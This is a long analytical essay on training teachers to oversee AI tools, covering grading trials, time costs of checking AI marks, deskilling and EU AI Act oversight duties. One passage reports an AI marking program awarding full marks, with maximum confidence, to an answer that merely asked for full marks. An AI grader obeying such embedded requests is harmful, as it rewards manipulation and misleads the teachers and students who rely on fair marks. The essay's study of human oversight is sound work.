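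Teachers' use of AI has grown faster than their training in it. RAND found that 53% of English, mathematics and science teachers used AI for planning or teaching in spring 2025, up more than 25 percentage points in a year (Route Fifty, *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds*, 2025). A survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, found that 85% of teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year. *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (GovTech, 2026) reports that only about half of teachers had received any training or information about AI from their school.

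These figures measure only whether teachers attended training. One version of the American TALIS questionnaire, in NCES's *TALIS 2024 Main Study Data Collection*, has a single yes-or-no item on whether a teacher's professional learning included AI. Its other AI questions cover teachers' opinions of the technology, what they use it for and why some avoid it. Teachers could give the same answers to all of these questions whether they reread every AI grade or none.

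Two thirds of teachers in the survey believe that AI makes inappropriate or incorrect recommendations, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions. A course that mainly warns teachers that AI can be wrong will tell most of them little. The post also welcomes the strong link between having AI training and using AI, as a sign that teachers aren't working it out alone. But keen users may be more likely to sign up for courses, and heavier use isn't evidence of better checking.

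Teachers' reports of how much more training they need are just as hard to interpret. In about half of the education systems in TALIS, teachers who had attended AI training were less likely to report a high need for more. In eight systems they were more likely to, and the OECD suggests that the training may have been poor or may have made teachers aware of how much they didn't know. A lower reported need is also ambiguous, because teachers may have become skilled or may only feel more comfortable.

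### What the courses teach

American schools often begin AI training with ways to save time, such as drafting lesson plans and emails to parents, and many stop there. Jessica Garner of ISTE+ASCD, an organisation that trains teachers, told Heubeck that schools "can't stop with efficiencies". Garner suggested using AI to adapt lessons for different students and to assess how students think. These are good uses of AI, but they would also give teachers more output to check.

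Teachers interviewed for WestEd's *What Teachers Want From AI* (2026) wanted hands-on training in which they would try a tool, get poor output, revise the prompt and try again. This practice is useful, but it starts after the teacher has recognised that the output is poor, and noticing faults in output that looks fine is a harder skill.

A course at St. Paul's School in São Paulo came closer to oversight training. In ISTE+ASCD's *What I Learned from Training 50 Teachers in AI Literacy* (2026), Roney Nascimento, who ran the course, describes starting with tutorials on prompts and getting "polite nods followed by zero implementation". The version that replaced the tutorials had six modules and began with the risks of AI. In the second module, teachers asked a chatbot to plan a lesson on a topic they had never taught. Some plans were superficial or confidently wrong. One teacher typed "Make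 a lesson on fractions" for a class of 11-year-olds and got algebraic notation suited to 16-year-olds.

The teacher spotted that mismatch at once, and the group sensibly concluded that they should write more specific prompts. Nobody counted the errors the group missed. An unfamiliar topic is good for showing teachers that they can be fooled, provided someone who knows the topic then tells them what they missed. Nascimento judges the course by its effect on trust and confidence, and by the small groups of teachers who were still sharing prompts six months later.

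Evidence from India suggests that teachers can start using AI well before they understand it. In a large survey by the Central Square Foundation, an Indian education nonprofit, about half of the teachers described AI as a search engine, according to EdTech Hub, which works on education technology in poorer countries. A teacher who believes this might assume that a quotation in a chatbot's answer must come from a real page. The foundation has since developed a curriculum, AI Samarth, that now reaches 2.2 million teachers. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching and learning with AI*, interviewed 20 teachers at two private schools in Delhi and also found that technical skills were developing faster than the ability to evaluate output critically.

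### Has anyone measured the effect on judgement?

The best-known early programme aimed to change teachers' trust. *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program to improve it* (Tanya Nazaretsky and colleagues, 2022) describes science teachers working with a program called AI-Grader. They learned how it reached its decisions compared with human experts and how it could complement their own work. The teachers became less concerned and more trusting.

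Raising trust was a reasonable goal at the time, because teachers who reject a good grading program get no benefit from it. But a rise in trust is an improvement only if trust was too low before. If AI-Grader had been wrong on a third of answers, the same result would have been a failure. Training that aims at calibrated trust needs two versions of the exercise, one with an accurate grader and one with a poor grader, and should count as successful only if teachers come to rely more on the accurate grader and less on the poor one.

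Trials that measure whether training makes teachers better at catching errors are hard to find. In the Michigan and Turkey experiments, everyone who used the AI also received training, so the effect of the training can't be separated from the effect of the tool.

*Teaching with AI* describes a larger randomised trial of training modules that the American Institutes for Research plans to run in public schools in 2026–27. It will measure effects on teachers and students using surveys, focus groups and teachers' logs about efficiency, personalisation and student engagement. Those records would not include errors that teachers didn't notice. Adding 20 pieces of marked work with known mistakes to the final survey would be an easy way to test whether teachers catch such errors.

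Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek grading experiment, is preparing a training programme on oversight. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying that teachers will learn "how to recognize when your own judgment is likely to go astray". The tendency to defer to harsh AI marks would be an obvious first topic. But knowing about a bias often isn't enough to remove it, so the programme's value will depend on whether teachers also practise countering it.

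### Practising on planted errors

A department could run such practice with about 40 old essays, each with a mark that two experienced teachers have agreed on. Half of the essays would also have a correct machine mark, a quarter one that is too harsh, and a quarter one that is too generous. The wrong marks would preferably be real mistakes the program has made, because invented ones may be unrealistically easy to spot.

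1. Teachers mark the first few essays without seeing the machine's marks. Uma and colleagues included this step in a practice round, but its benefit is still unproven.

2. Teachers see the machine's mark, decide whether to change it and write one sentence explaining why, so that they can later compare reasons as well as totals.

3. They work through the remaining essays without knowing which marks are wrong. Researchers have already given teachers planted errors in both directions, in the Greek experiment, but to test the teachers and not to train them.

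4. They learn straight away how many errors they caught and how many correct marks they changed. Feedback of this kind helped people learn to recognise AI-written text, in the study by Milička and colleagues. Nobody seems to have tested it on teachers reviewing AI grades.

5. They repeat the exercise with a different program, or a new version of the same one. A teacher who has only memorised that the old program misreads faint handwriting will do worse here than one who has learned to look for a new program's weak spots. This step is untested too.

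Other professions have more experience with planted errors. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who experienced a few of the adviser's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. Airport security equipment projects images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. In England, exam boards mix scripts with agreed marks into the work of their examiners, many of whom are teachers, and can stop examiners whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones. A school could adapt the exam boards' method with few additions, since it already has the scripts and the markers.

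Counting false overrides in step 4 is essential because a teacher can catch more errors just by becoming more suspicious. The table uses the imaginary teacher from the simple model of review and a program that gets 20% of essays wrong.

| | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong grades after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 5% | 12% |
| After training that only raises suspicion | 75% | 11% | 14% |
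| After training that improves judgement | 75% | 5% | 9% |

Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the teacher in the second row is no better at telling right grades from wrong ones than before the course. If a course reported only the catch rate, both results would look equally successful.

The share of marks with planted errors also matters. Teachers stay alert when half of the marks are wrong, but real software may get only one grade in 20 wrong. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target in cluttered images. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Teachers who do well in a workshop could likewise do worse later, when most of the grades they check are correct. After the workshop, a department could occasionally plant an error in ordinary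 marking and have the software restore the true grade before the student sees it.

If a teacher catches 12 of 20 planted errors in one session, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the score is too imprecise for ranking staff. Comparing groups is easier. If lasting differences between teachers account for about a tenth of the variation, detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75% would take roughly 25 teachers with training and 25 without, each tested on 20 planted errors. A single large district could run that trial in a day, yet programmes for hundreds of thousands of teachers have gone ahead without one.

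### Four large programmes

The biggest American effort is the National Academy for AI Instruction, which the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announced in July 2025 with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It held its first training session in New York on 18 March 2026 and aims to train 400,000 teachers (Vilcarino, 2026, *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?*). England, Estonia and South Korea have each taken a different approach.

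| Programme | Who runs it | Scale | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academy for AI Instruction, US | A teachers' union, with money from AI companies | Aim of 400,000 teachers | Workshops and online courses on using AI in the classroom |
| Support materials, England (June 2025) | The Department for Education, with a school trust and the Chartered College of Teaching | Free to any school | Modules on understanding AI, interacting with it, using it safely and examples of use |
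| AI Leap, Estonia (from September 2025) | The state and private partners | About 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers planned for the first year | AI literacy, self-directed learning and digital ethics |
| Training for AI textbooks, South Korea | The education ministry | National | Teaching with the new digital textbooks |

England's materials and Estonia's workshops are mostly general AI training, while South Korea's preparation for the textbooks was closer to tool training. The American academy combines the two. England's module on safe use makes a start on oversight by covering false and biased output, but finding a false sentence in a worksheet takes more than reading that output can be false.

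Training hours are harder to compare than headcounts, because schools work through England's materials at their own pace and the American target counts teachers regardless of how long each one trains. The two online AI courses from ISTE (now part of ISTE+ASCD) take 15 hours each, according to *Integrating AI Competencies Into Teacher Education Programs* (Eguchi, George and colleagues, 2026). The academy's initial $23 million comes to about $58 for each of the 400,000 teachers. That could pay for good online materials and perhaps a short workshop, but not for much individual feedback. The planted-error exercise would therefore have to run largely on computers, which are good at marking answers against a key.

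Training on a specific tool can lose much of its value when the tool changes, as South Korea's experience shows. More than 60% of its lower secondary teachers reported professional learning on AI in 2024, one of the highest shares in TALIS. AI textbooks for mathematics, English and computing reached classrooms in March 2025, but in August the National Assembly stripped them of official textbook status, leaving them as optional supplementary material. If a school dropped the books, teachers lost most of the benefit of learning where to find the controls, but those who had learned to question an estimate of what a student knows could still use that skill with the next program.

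Carole Basile, dean of Arizona State University's teaching college, says training should move from individual tools to helping teachers make their own (Education Week, 2026). Building a chatbot teaches people how much its behavior depends on its instructions. But it may also make them fonder of the chatbot, and people are often poor at finding faults in their own work, so a colleague should test it.

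### Should AI companies pay for the training?

Critics of the American academy object that companies are paying to train the teachers who will bring their products to millions of children. A company benefits when teachers use its chatbot more, but doesn't obviously benefit when they learn to list its mistakes. Even if no one is dishonest, a course that depends on this funding could come to focus on what the product does well. Participants at EdTech Hub's event asked how teachers could avoid correcting outputs on behalf of AI companies.

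The union replies that AI is already in schools, and that teachers are better off shaping its use than leaving it to others. Its president, Randi Weingarten, has argued for putting teachers in control. Few unions or districts could pay for a programme this size alone, and the companies know things about how their models fail that an outside trainer would take months to discover. At the same EdTech Hub event, Jayna Devani of OpenAI argued for building teachers' ability to judge what is useful, safe and educationally sound, rather than training them on specific tools. That approach partly answers the charge that company-funded training is a sales pitch, although general training can also increase sales.

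Both sides could test this instead of guessing at motives. The academy could have teachers look for planted errors, chosen by an independent group, in output from its funders' models. It could then publish how often teachers caught the errors and how often they overrode correct output. A company that agreed would be funding evidence about its own product's weaknesses, which would be a strong answer to the critics. Public funding doesn't remove the conflict of interest. South Korea's ministry was training teachers to use textbooks that it was also promoting, and a course that dwelt on their faults would have embarrassed it.

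### Correcting work you can't yet do

Practice with planted errors depends on the teacher being able to do the work unaided, and trainee teachers often can't. Someone who has never planned a lesson on fractions has no plan of their own to compare with the chatbot's, and has not yet seen students make mistakes such as adding the denominators.

Klein's *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (2026) reports that most American teacher education programmes now offer at least some instruction on AI. In 2024, CRPE's *AI Is Evolving, but Teacher Prep Is Lagging* found that 59% of the education schools that answered a survey did so, usually within existing courses and with a narrow focus. According to Eguchi and colleagues, new teachers tend to teach as they were taught, using flashcards for multiplication, for example, but they have no memories of learning with AI to draw on.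 Eguchi and colleagues want teacher educators to demonstrate good use of AI and to build in regular pauses for questioning what it produces.

Questioning helps only if the trainee can recognise a bad answer. An experiment in medicine suggests how much experience matters. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%, so experience is a partial defence at best. Marking an essay differs from reading an X-ray, however, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on trainee teachers.

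Relying on AI may also slow trainees in learning the skills they need to review its work competently. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Turkish high school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice, but then scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. Using AI to plan lessons could hinder trainees in the same way. EdTech Hub's participants asked where teachers will develop their craft if AI takes over planning, feedback and assessment design, since teachers develop it by doing those tasks.

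That is a good reason to make trainees plan and mark unaided first, but a weak one for keeping AI out of their training altogether. They will soon work in schools that use it, and they can learn from comparing its work with their own. The experienced tutors in the Eedi trial said they picked up ideas from the AI's drafts. A trainee could plan the fractions lesson, read the chatbot's plan, list the differences and defend a choice on each to an experienced teacher. A trainee who reads the chatbot's plan first may never find out what they would have left out.

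A trainee who marks essays less accurately than a program can still help correct it by finding disagreements and leaving the decision to a mentor. Suppose the program gets 10% of essays wrong and the trainee gets 25% wrong. If the trainee overrides every mark they disagree with, the class ends up with the trainee's 25% error rate. If the trainee instead marks 100 essays without seeing the program's marks, the mentor can settle the ones where the two differ. Assuming the trainee's and program's mistakes are unrelated and the mentor is always right, the mentor has to read about 30 essays, and at most two or three of the program's ten errors remain.

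In practice, the program's and the trainee's mistakes would overlap, because a beginner may well mismark the same essays as the program, and more errors would get through. But each disputed essay also gives the trainee an expert's verdict on a judgement they have just made, which ordinary marking rarely provides. Once the trainee marks a type of work reliably, the mentor can let them decide disputes about it alone, perhaps for short answers in the first term and long essays a year later.

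New teachers may not see the need for this training. In TALIS, 24% of teachers in their first five years reported a high need for AI training, compared with 30% of those with more than ten years' experience. Many new teachers would also have nobody to settle the disputes, since only about one in four has an assigned mentor.

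## Does checking the machine take more time than it saves?

A teacher who can spot a program's mistakes still needs time to look for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a teacher has 120 essays and takes six minutes to mark each by hand. A program marks them instead, and the teacher checks its work. A quarter of the essays need a different mark or comment, and correcting each of those takes four more minutes.

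| How the teacher works | Average time per essay | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Marks by hand | 6 minutes | 12 hours |
| Checks each AI mark for 3 minutes, then makes changes | 4 minutes | 8 hours |
| Reads each essay in full for 6 minutes, then makes changes | 7 minutes | 14 hours |

The four hours saved in the second row come from spending three minutes on each essay instead of six. A teacher who reads as carefully as before works two hours longer than with no program. If a quarter of the essays need changes, checking saves time only if it takes less than five minutes an essay. To save time, the teacher has to give up part of the independent judgement that the check is supposed to provide.

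A full reading may still be worth the extra time, depending on how often the program is wrong. Suppose it misgrades 24 of 120 essays, and that the short check catches 60% of the errors and the full reading 90%. The full reading takes six hours longer and fixes about seven more grades, which is roughly 50 minutes for each additional fix. If the program misgrades only six essays, the same six hours fix about two more grades, at over three hours each. A school might reasonably spend those hours on something else, unless the grades decide something important.

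The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because marking includes writing as well as judging. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that an instructor who writes 200 words of feedback on each of 50 essays of 1,500 words reads and writes 85,000 words in total. Only 10,000 of those are the instructor's own, but writing is slower than reading. If the instructor reads 250 words a minute and writes 25 (I invented these speeds, and real ones vary by teacher), the reading takes five hours and the writing nearly seven.

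If an AI turns the instructor's 50-word notes into full comments, writing the notes takes about an hour and 40 minutes, and reading the AI's drafts takes another 40. That would save more than four hours without shortening the reading. But in the Michigan trial, a tool that drafted comments did not reduce marking time.

### What surveys and trials have measured

Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of 2,232 American public school teachers for the Walton Family Foundation, reports that teachers who use AI at least weekly save an average of 5.9 hours a week. Teachers estimated the hours AI saved or added in six kinds of work, including making worksheets, grading and administration, and Gallup subtracted the added hours. The figure therefore accounts for checking time only if teachers remembered to include it in their estimates. The evidence on quality is also self-reported. Of the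 teachers who used AI for grading and feedback, 57% thought it improved that work.

Only 32% of the teachers used AI weekly, and people who find that a tool saves them time are more likely to keep using it. Averaged over all teachers, the saving was 2.3 hours a week in schools with an AI policy and 1.7 hours in schools without one. Some of those hours may also be time teachers would never have spent. A teacher who makes five worksheets with AI might count the time needed to write all five, even if they would otherwise have reused last year's.

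A more recent poll gives some support to that suspicion. YouGov questioned 1,033 teachers in June 2026 for Bett, a British education technology show (Kenney, 2026, *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*). Half said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had cut their hours. One in ten said it had added to their workload.

The best evidence on planning comes from an English trial in summer 2024, which used a much weaker version of ChatGPT than teachers have now. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 68 schools, with 259 science teachers, either to use ChatGPT with a guide or to avoid generative AI. In the second half of the ten-week trial, the ChatGPT group averaged 56.2 minutes a week preparing lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds, compared with 81.5 minutes for the other group. The Education Endowment Foundation and the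 Hg Foundation funded the trial.

Teachers recorded their preparation time in a weekly diary, so the 25 minutes saved should already account for any checking they did while preparing. But the totals don't show how long they spent checking, if they checked at all. A panel of science teachers compared materials from the two groups without knowing which was which, and found no difference in quality. This is much better evidence than teachers' ratings of their own work. However, the teachers in the study chose which materials to submit and sent fewer than the researchers had hoped, so the comparison could easily have missed a worksheet with a bad mistake.

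Teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time. Poet and Aston note in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that checking may be a bigger task for these teachers. They may have saved more because planning took them longer to begin with. They may also have saved some of that time by skipping checks that a specialist would have made.

The 25-minute saving is much smaller than Gallup's 5.9 hours, but the trial covered only about five hours of teaching a week, and teachers typically used ChatGPT for about a third of those lessons. If the same rate held across 20 hours of teaching, the saving would be about an hour and 40 minutes.

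The evidence on marking is weaker. Jisc, a non-profit that supports technology in British colleges and universities, began a year-long pilot in 2025. Thirty-eight institutions used specialised marking tools, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*, and a separate strand tried general chatbots. Jisc collected participants' impressions through group sessions, forms and individual conversations. Its May 2026 reflections include no measurements of checking time, hours saved or marking accuracy.

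Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes the same dilemma as the essay example. It warns that AI feedback can steer educators' judgement, and that educators can end up only glancing at the feedback before clicking "next". Jisc doesn't blame this on laziness alone. If educators put significant effort into reviewing everything, it asks, "then what is the purpose of using AI at all?"

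Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) took the findings to mean that AI marking may not save academics time in the long run. Jisc's own post is more positive. It recommends that educators read the work and make notes before they see the AI's feedback, then have the AI write a second draft using those notes. Tom Moule, who leads Jisc's work on AI, told Times Higher Education that the benefit may be richer and faster feedback rather than time saved. According to Jisc's *Formative First* (2026), some institutions used the time they gained to set students extra practice tasks, which may benefit students but doesn't shorten the teacher's working day.

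Jisc's *AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (2025) notes that participants also had to spend time on set-up, training and getting used to the tools. In the essay example, two hours spent preparing a rubric would halve the saving on the first batch, though later batches could use the same rubric. Jisc published a fuller report in November 2026. Student Voice AI's *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells survey analysis, says the report found AI most useful for limited tasks such as expanding an educator's notes.

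### Checking only some of the work

Schools can save more time by having teachers check only the marks that the program is unsure of. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CHiL(L)Grader* on three collections of short answers. Their system marked between 35% and 65% of the answers by itself, with what they count as expert-level agreement, and sent the rest to a person.

A marking program can be confident in a wrong mark and not send it for review. In a test of a similar system, *CHiLLER* (2026), the program's mark matched the teacher's on 82.1% of the answers it accepted and 34.5% of those it sent for review. The answers it sent needed checking more often, but nearly one in five of the marks it accepted still differed from the teacher's. Before the developers had adapted it properly, the program also gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that just asked for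 full marks.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) explains that confidence scores are useful only if they are calibrated, so that marks with a confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. In the *CHiLLER* test, calibration varied greatly between courses. A school would need to compare the program's marks with teachers' marks in each subject before choosing a cutoff, which also takes time. Even then, a program that marks everyone slightly too high may never report low confidence, so a teacher who checks only the doubtful cases won't see the error, as with the confidence tags in TC-MAG. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes research that found AI marks were too high on average.

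Some estimates of the time saved leave out the time teachers spend looking for confident mistakes. *Pensieve Grader* (2025), which describes a platform for marking handwritten science and mathematics, gives savings of 40% to 80%. Its formula counts marking time for every low-confidence answer and every confident mistake, but none for confident marks that are right. Suppose the program is confident about 80 of the 120 essays and wrong on four of them. The formula allows time for 44 essays, or 4.4 hours. But the teacher doesn't know which four are wrong, and spending even three minutes checking each of the 80 would bring the total to eight hours.

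A teacher can better find consistent faults, such as grading everyone too generously, by marking a random sample of essays without seeing the program's marks. Marking 20 of the 120 essays this way takes two hours, but it misses most isolated errors. If 12 of the 120 essays have wrong grades, the sample will include only two of them on average.

A teacher who checks a sample of the AI's grades should draw it from the whole pile, not just the first 20 essays. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and Li (2026) had two AI models mark 180 submissions from a graduate software engineering course. As a session went on, the models' standards drifted away from those of human markers. A sample from the whole pile could reveal this drift, which would not show up in the first 20 essays. Grading each essay in a fresh session would keep the earlier conversation from carrying over.

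Another option is to review everything that counts towards an important result and check practice work lightly. Jisc recommends starting with practice work for similar reasons, but notes that misleading feedback can still harm learning. Errors on low-stakes work can also add up. A student who is told every week that a weak argument is fine may not learn otherwise until the exam. A homework grade that seemed unimportant in October may help decide which class a student joins in January.

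Schools could also reserve full reviews for marks near a grade boundary, where one point can change the result. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found particularly worrying discrepancies in AI marking at boundaries and for the best and weakest work. But if the program's marks determine which essays are near a boundary, teachers will miss some of the worst errors, such as a mark far below the pass boundary for an essay that deserved a bare pass.

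A second reader can catch errors the first one missed, but if a colleague repeats the three-minute check on all 120 essays, the total rises by six hours to 14, which is longer than marking by hand. Two readers who each catch 60% of the errors would together catch 84% if their misses were unrelated. They would probably catch fewer, because both have seen the same AI mark and may find the same mistakes hard to notice.

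The AI can be the second reader instead. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, suggests using large gaps between human and AI marks to choose which work to check again. This protects the teacher's independent judgement but adds to the marking time. ai@cam's *AI in university assessment* reports that AI and human markers agreed on the degree band for only 35% to 63% of work, depending on the university. If every disagreement took four minutes to settle, 120 essays would need three to five extra hours. Flagging only the largest gaps would take less time, but would miss small errors and any error that the teacher and the AI both made.

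For routine marking, combining confidence scores with sampling seems most sensible. In the example with 80 confident marks, the teacher could mark the other 40 essays by hand in four hours, then spend two more on a random 20 of the 80. This takes half as long as marking everything. The sample would have about a 69% chance of including at least one of the four confident mistakes, and on average three of the four would remain. If the sample reveals a cause that the mistakes share, such as a vague rubric item, the teacher can fix it and run the program again.

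### Can teachers keep a skill they rarely use?

All of these savings depend on teachers marking less, and marking is how they learned to judge students' work. In Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI*, Naomi Winstone, a professor of educational psychology at the University of Surrey, warns of a risk to "the craft of feedback". Her warning is a prediction, not a measurement of teachers' skill, and some of the best-known measurements come from other professions.

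In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The two groups of patients were different, and the doctors' workload may have changed, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop. But these doctors still did every examination themselves, so a teacher who stops reading most essays gives up much more practice than they did.

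In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator without automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking the plane's position and recognising failed instruments. The researchers suggest that pilots may keep these mental skills better if they actively follow what the automation is doing. If teaching is similar, a teacher who has only lightly checked a machine's work for years might still be able to apply a rubric, but be slower to work out what a student was thinking.

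The comparison has limits, because teachers still hear students' misconceptions in class and an essay doesn't require split-second decisions. Marking by hand is also an imperfect way to practise judgement, since teachers rarely find out which of their marks were wrong. Checking an AI can sharpen that judgement, as it did for the Michigan assistants who reread a passage because the AI's assessment differed from theirs.

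A teacher who reads fewer essays also learns less about the current class, even if their grading skills don't decline. A teacher who has read all 120 essays knows that a third of the students confuse correlation with cause, and which quiet student has started to write well. The program could summarize the essays, but a teacher who hasn't read them has little basis for doubting the summary.

The random sample can help with both problems, because marking the 20 essays to test the program also gives the teacher practice and a look at the class's work. To find out whether that is enough, a department could have its teachers mark a few essays without AI each year, compare their marks with grades already agreed for those essays, and see whether their accuracy falls.

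## Who has the authority to override, and who answers for a missed error?

A teacher who has the skill and time to find a wrong grade still needs the authority to change it. In summer 2020, a statistical formula decided most A-level grades in England, and teachers who thought a student's result was wrong could do almost nothing about it.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

The government had cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. For each subject, schools sent the exam boards the grade each student would probably have achieved and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual, the exams regulator, adjusted the schools' grades because it expected some schools to be generous and others severe, according to its *Privacy impact statement* (2020).

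The formula started from the grades the school's previous students had achieved in the subject. It adjusted for how the current students' earlier exam results compared with those of the previous students. The exam boards then gave out the resulting grades in the order teachers had ranked their students. In large classes, the grades teachers had proposed had no effect.

If the formula allowed two A grades in a class of 20 and the teacher thought four students deserved one, the third and fourth students in the ranking got a B, however good their work was. The teacher could have ranked the third student higher, but only by ranking another student lower. The limit was hardest on strong students at schools with modest past results. Ofqual knew of the problem, and its *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* describes a search for such students before results day.

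Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) promised schools "the fairest and most accurate results possible". When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. A school could appeal if an exam board had used the wrong data, but not just because its teachers disagreed with a student's grade. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them the same evening.

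The formula didn't work for very small classes, so teachers' grades counted in full or in part for those classes. FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) gives this as a reason why results rose more in subjects with few students, such as music and modern languages. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and their share of top grades rose by more than state comprehensives' share did.

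On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave in. Students received their teachers' grade wherever it was higher than the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* explains. The share of A-level grades at A or A* was about 25% in 2019. In 2020 it would have been about 28% under the formula, but it ended at about 38%. It reached about 45% in 2021, when teachers again decided the grades, and fell to about 27% in 2023, after exams had resumed and Ofqual had tightened the standard.

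Students can't have improved that much in one year, so many of the teachers' grades must have been too high. Each grade could still have been defensible. If ten students each have a 40% chance of an A, a teacher who gives them all the benefit of the doubt awards ten As, while an exam would have produced about four. A teacher who looks at one student at a time can't easily see this discrepancy. The rule for the reversal also pushed grades up, because it corrected calculated grades that were too low but not ones that were too high.

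Competent teachers therefore could not help a misgraded student while they lacked the authority to correct the result. Giving them that authority without any check then caused different errors. Individual appeals with evidence would have served the brilliant student at an ordinary school better, but the formula had lowered about 280,000 grades, far too many to review before university places filled up.

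It was unclear who was to blame. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the formula had worked as its designers intended. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned, and the most senior civil servant at the education department lost his job.

### Which school software does EU law cover?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed binding law on human oversight of automated systems like those used in classrooms. Most of its duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the current text, lists four such uses in education: deciding on admission or assigning students to schools and programmes, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student should receive, and watching for prohibited behaviour during tests.

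The table follows the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which expl-ains where the boundaries lie. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and doesn't seem to have adopted a final version by early December.

| What the software does | Class under the draft |
|---|---|
| Proposes marks that count towards a final grade | High-risk |
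| Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | High-risk |
| Monitors students for cheating during an exam | High-risk |
| Adjusts the difficulty of exercises in a tutoring program | Not high-risk |
| Shows teachers students' progress and engagement | Not high-risk |
| Checks homework for plagiarism | Not high-risk |

The draft distinguishes assessment that leads to a grade or qualification from feedback that helps a student learn. A learning assistant that only gives feedback isn't high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if its end-of-unit reports help the teacher decide grades.

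This reading seems narrower than the law itself. The Act covers the evaluation of learning outcomes even when a system uses them to "steer the learning process", which fairly describes tutoring software that moves a student on at a mastery threshold. The Commission's guidelines do not settle what the Act means, and a court could disagree with them.

The treatment of homework is harder to defend on grounds of harm. An AI-text detector would presumably be excluded, like a plagiarism checker, because a teacher runs it on finished work and not during a supervised test. Yet a false accusation over an essay can harm a student more than a slightly wrong mark. Dropout warnings don't clearly fit any of the four uses.

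A grading system stays in the high-risk class even if the company adds a button for the teacher to approve each grade. The law firm Freshfields calls this one of the draft's most significant clarifications. The Act does exempt some minor tasks, such as averaging marks that teachers have already given, but it never exempts a system that builds profiles of individual people.

### Competence, training and authority

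Article 14 of the Act sets out what the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the wording as amended in July 2026, the overseer must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
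- stop the system safely.

These duties fall mainly on the *provider*, the company that supplies the system, which must build it so that oversight is possible. Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organisation or person using the system. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Teachers in England in 2020 knew their students well enough but would not have had the necessary authority.

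Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that must be caught. A school could formally comply by appointing a trained teacher with full power to change grades, even if that teacher missed half of the errors. Much will depend on what support regulators accept as "necessary", especially whether it includes time.

A separate duty on AI literacy, in Article 4, applies to every AI system a school uses, including a lesson planner. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a comparison of the old and new wording, organisations previously had to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the burden on smaller organisations as the reason for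 the change. A school could probably comply by offering a sensible course, whether or not its teachers became better at finding errors.

The amendment also changed the dates:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight of high-risk systems in education (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
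| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

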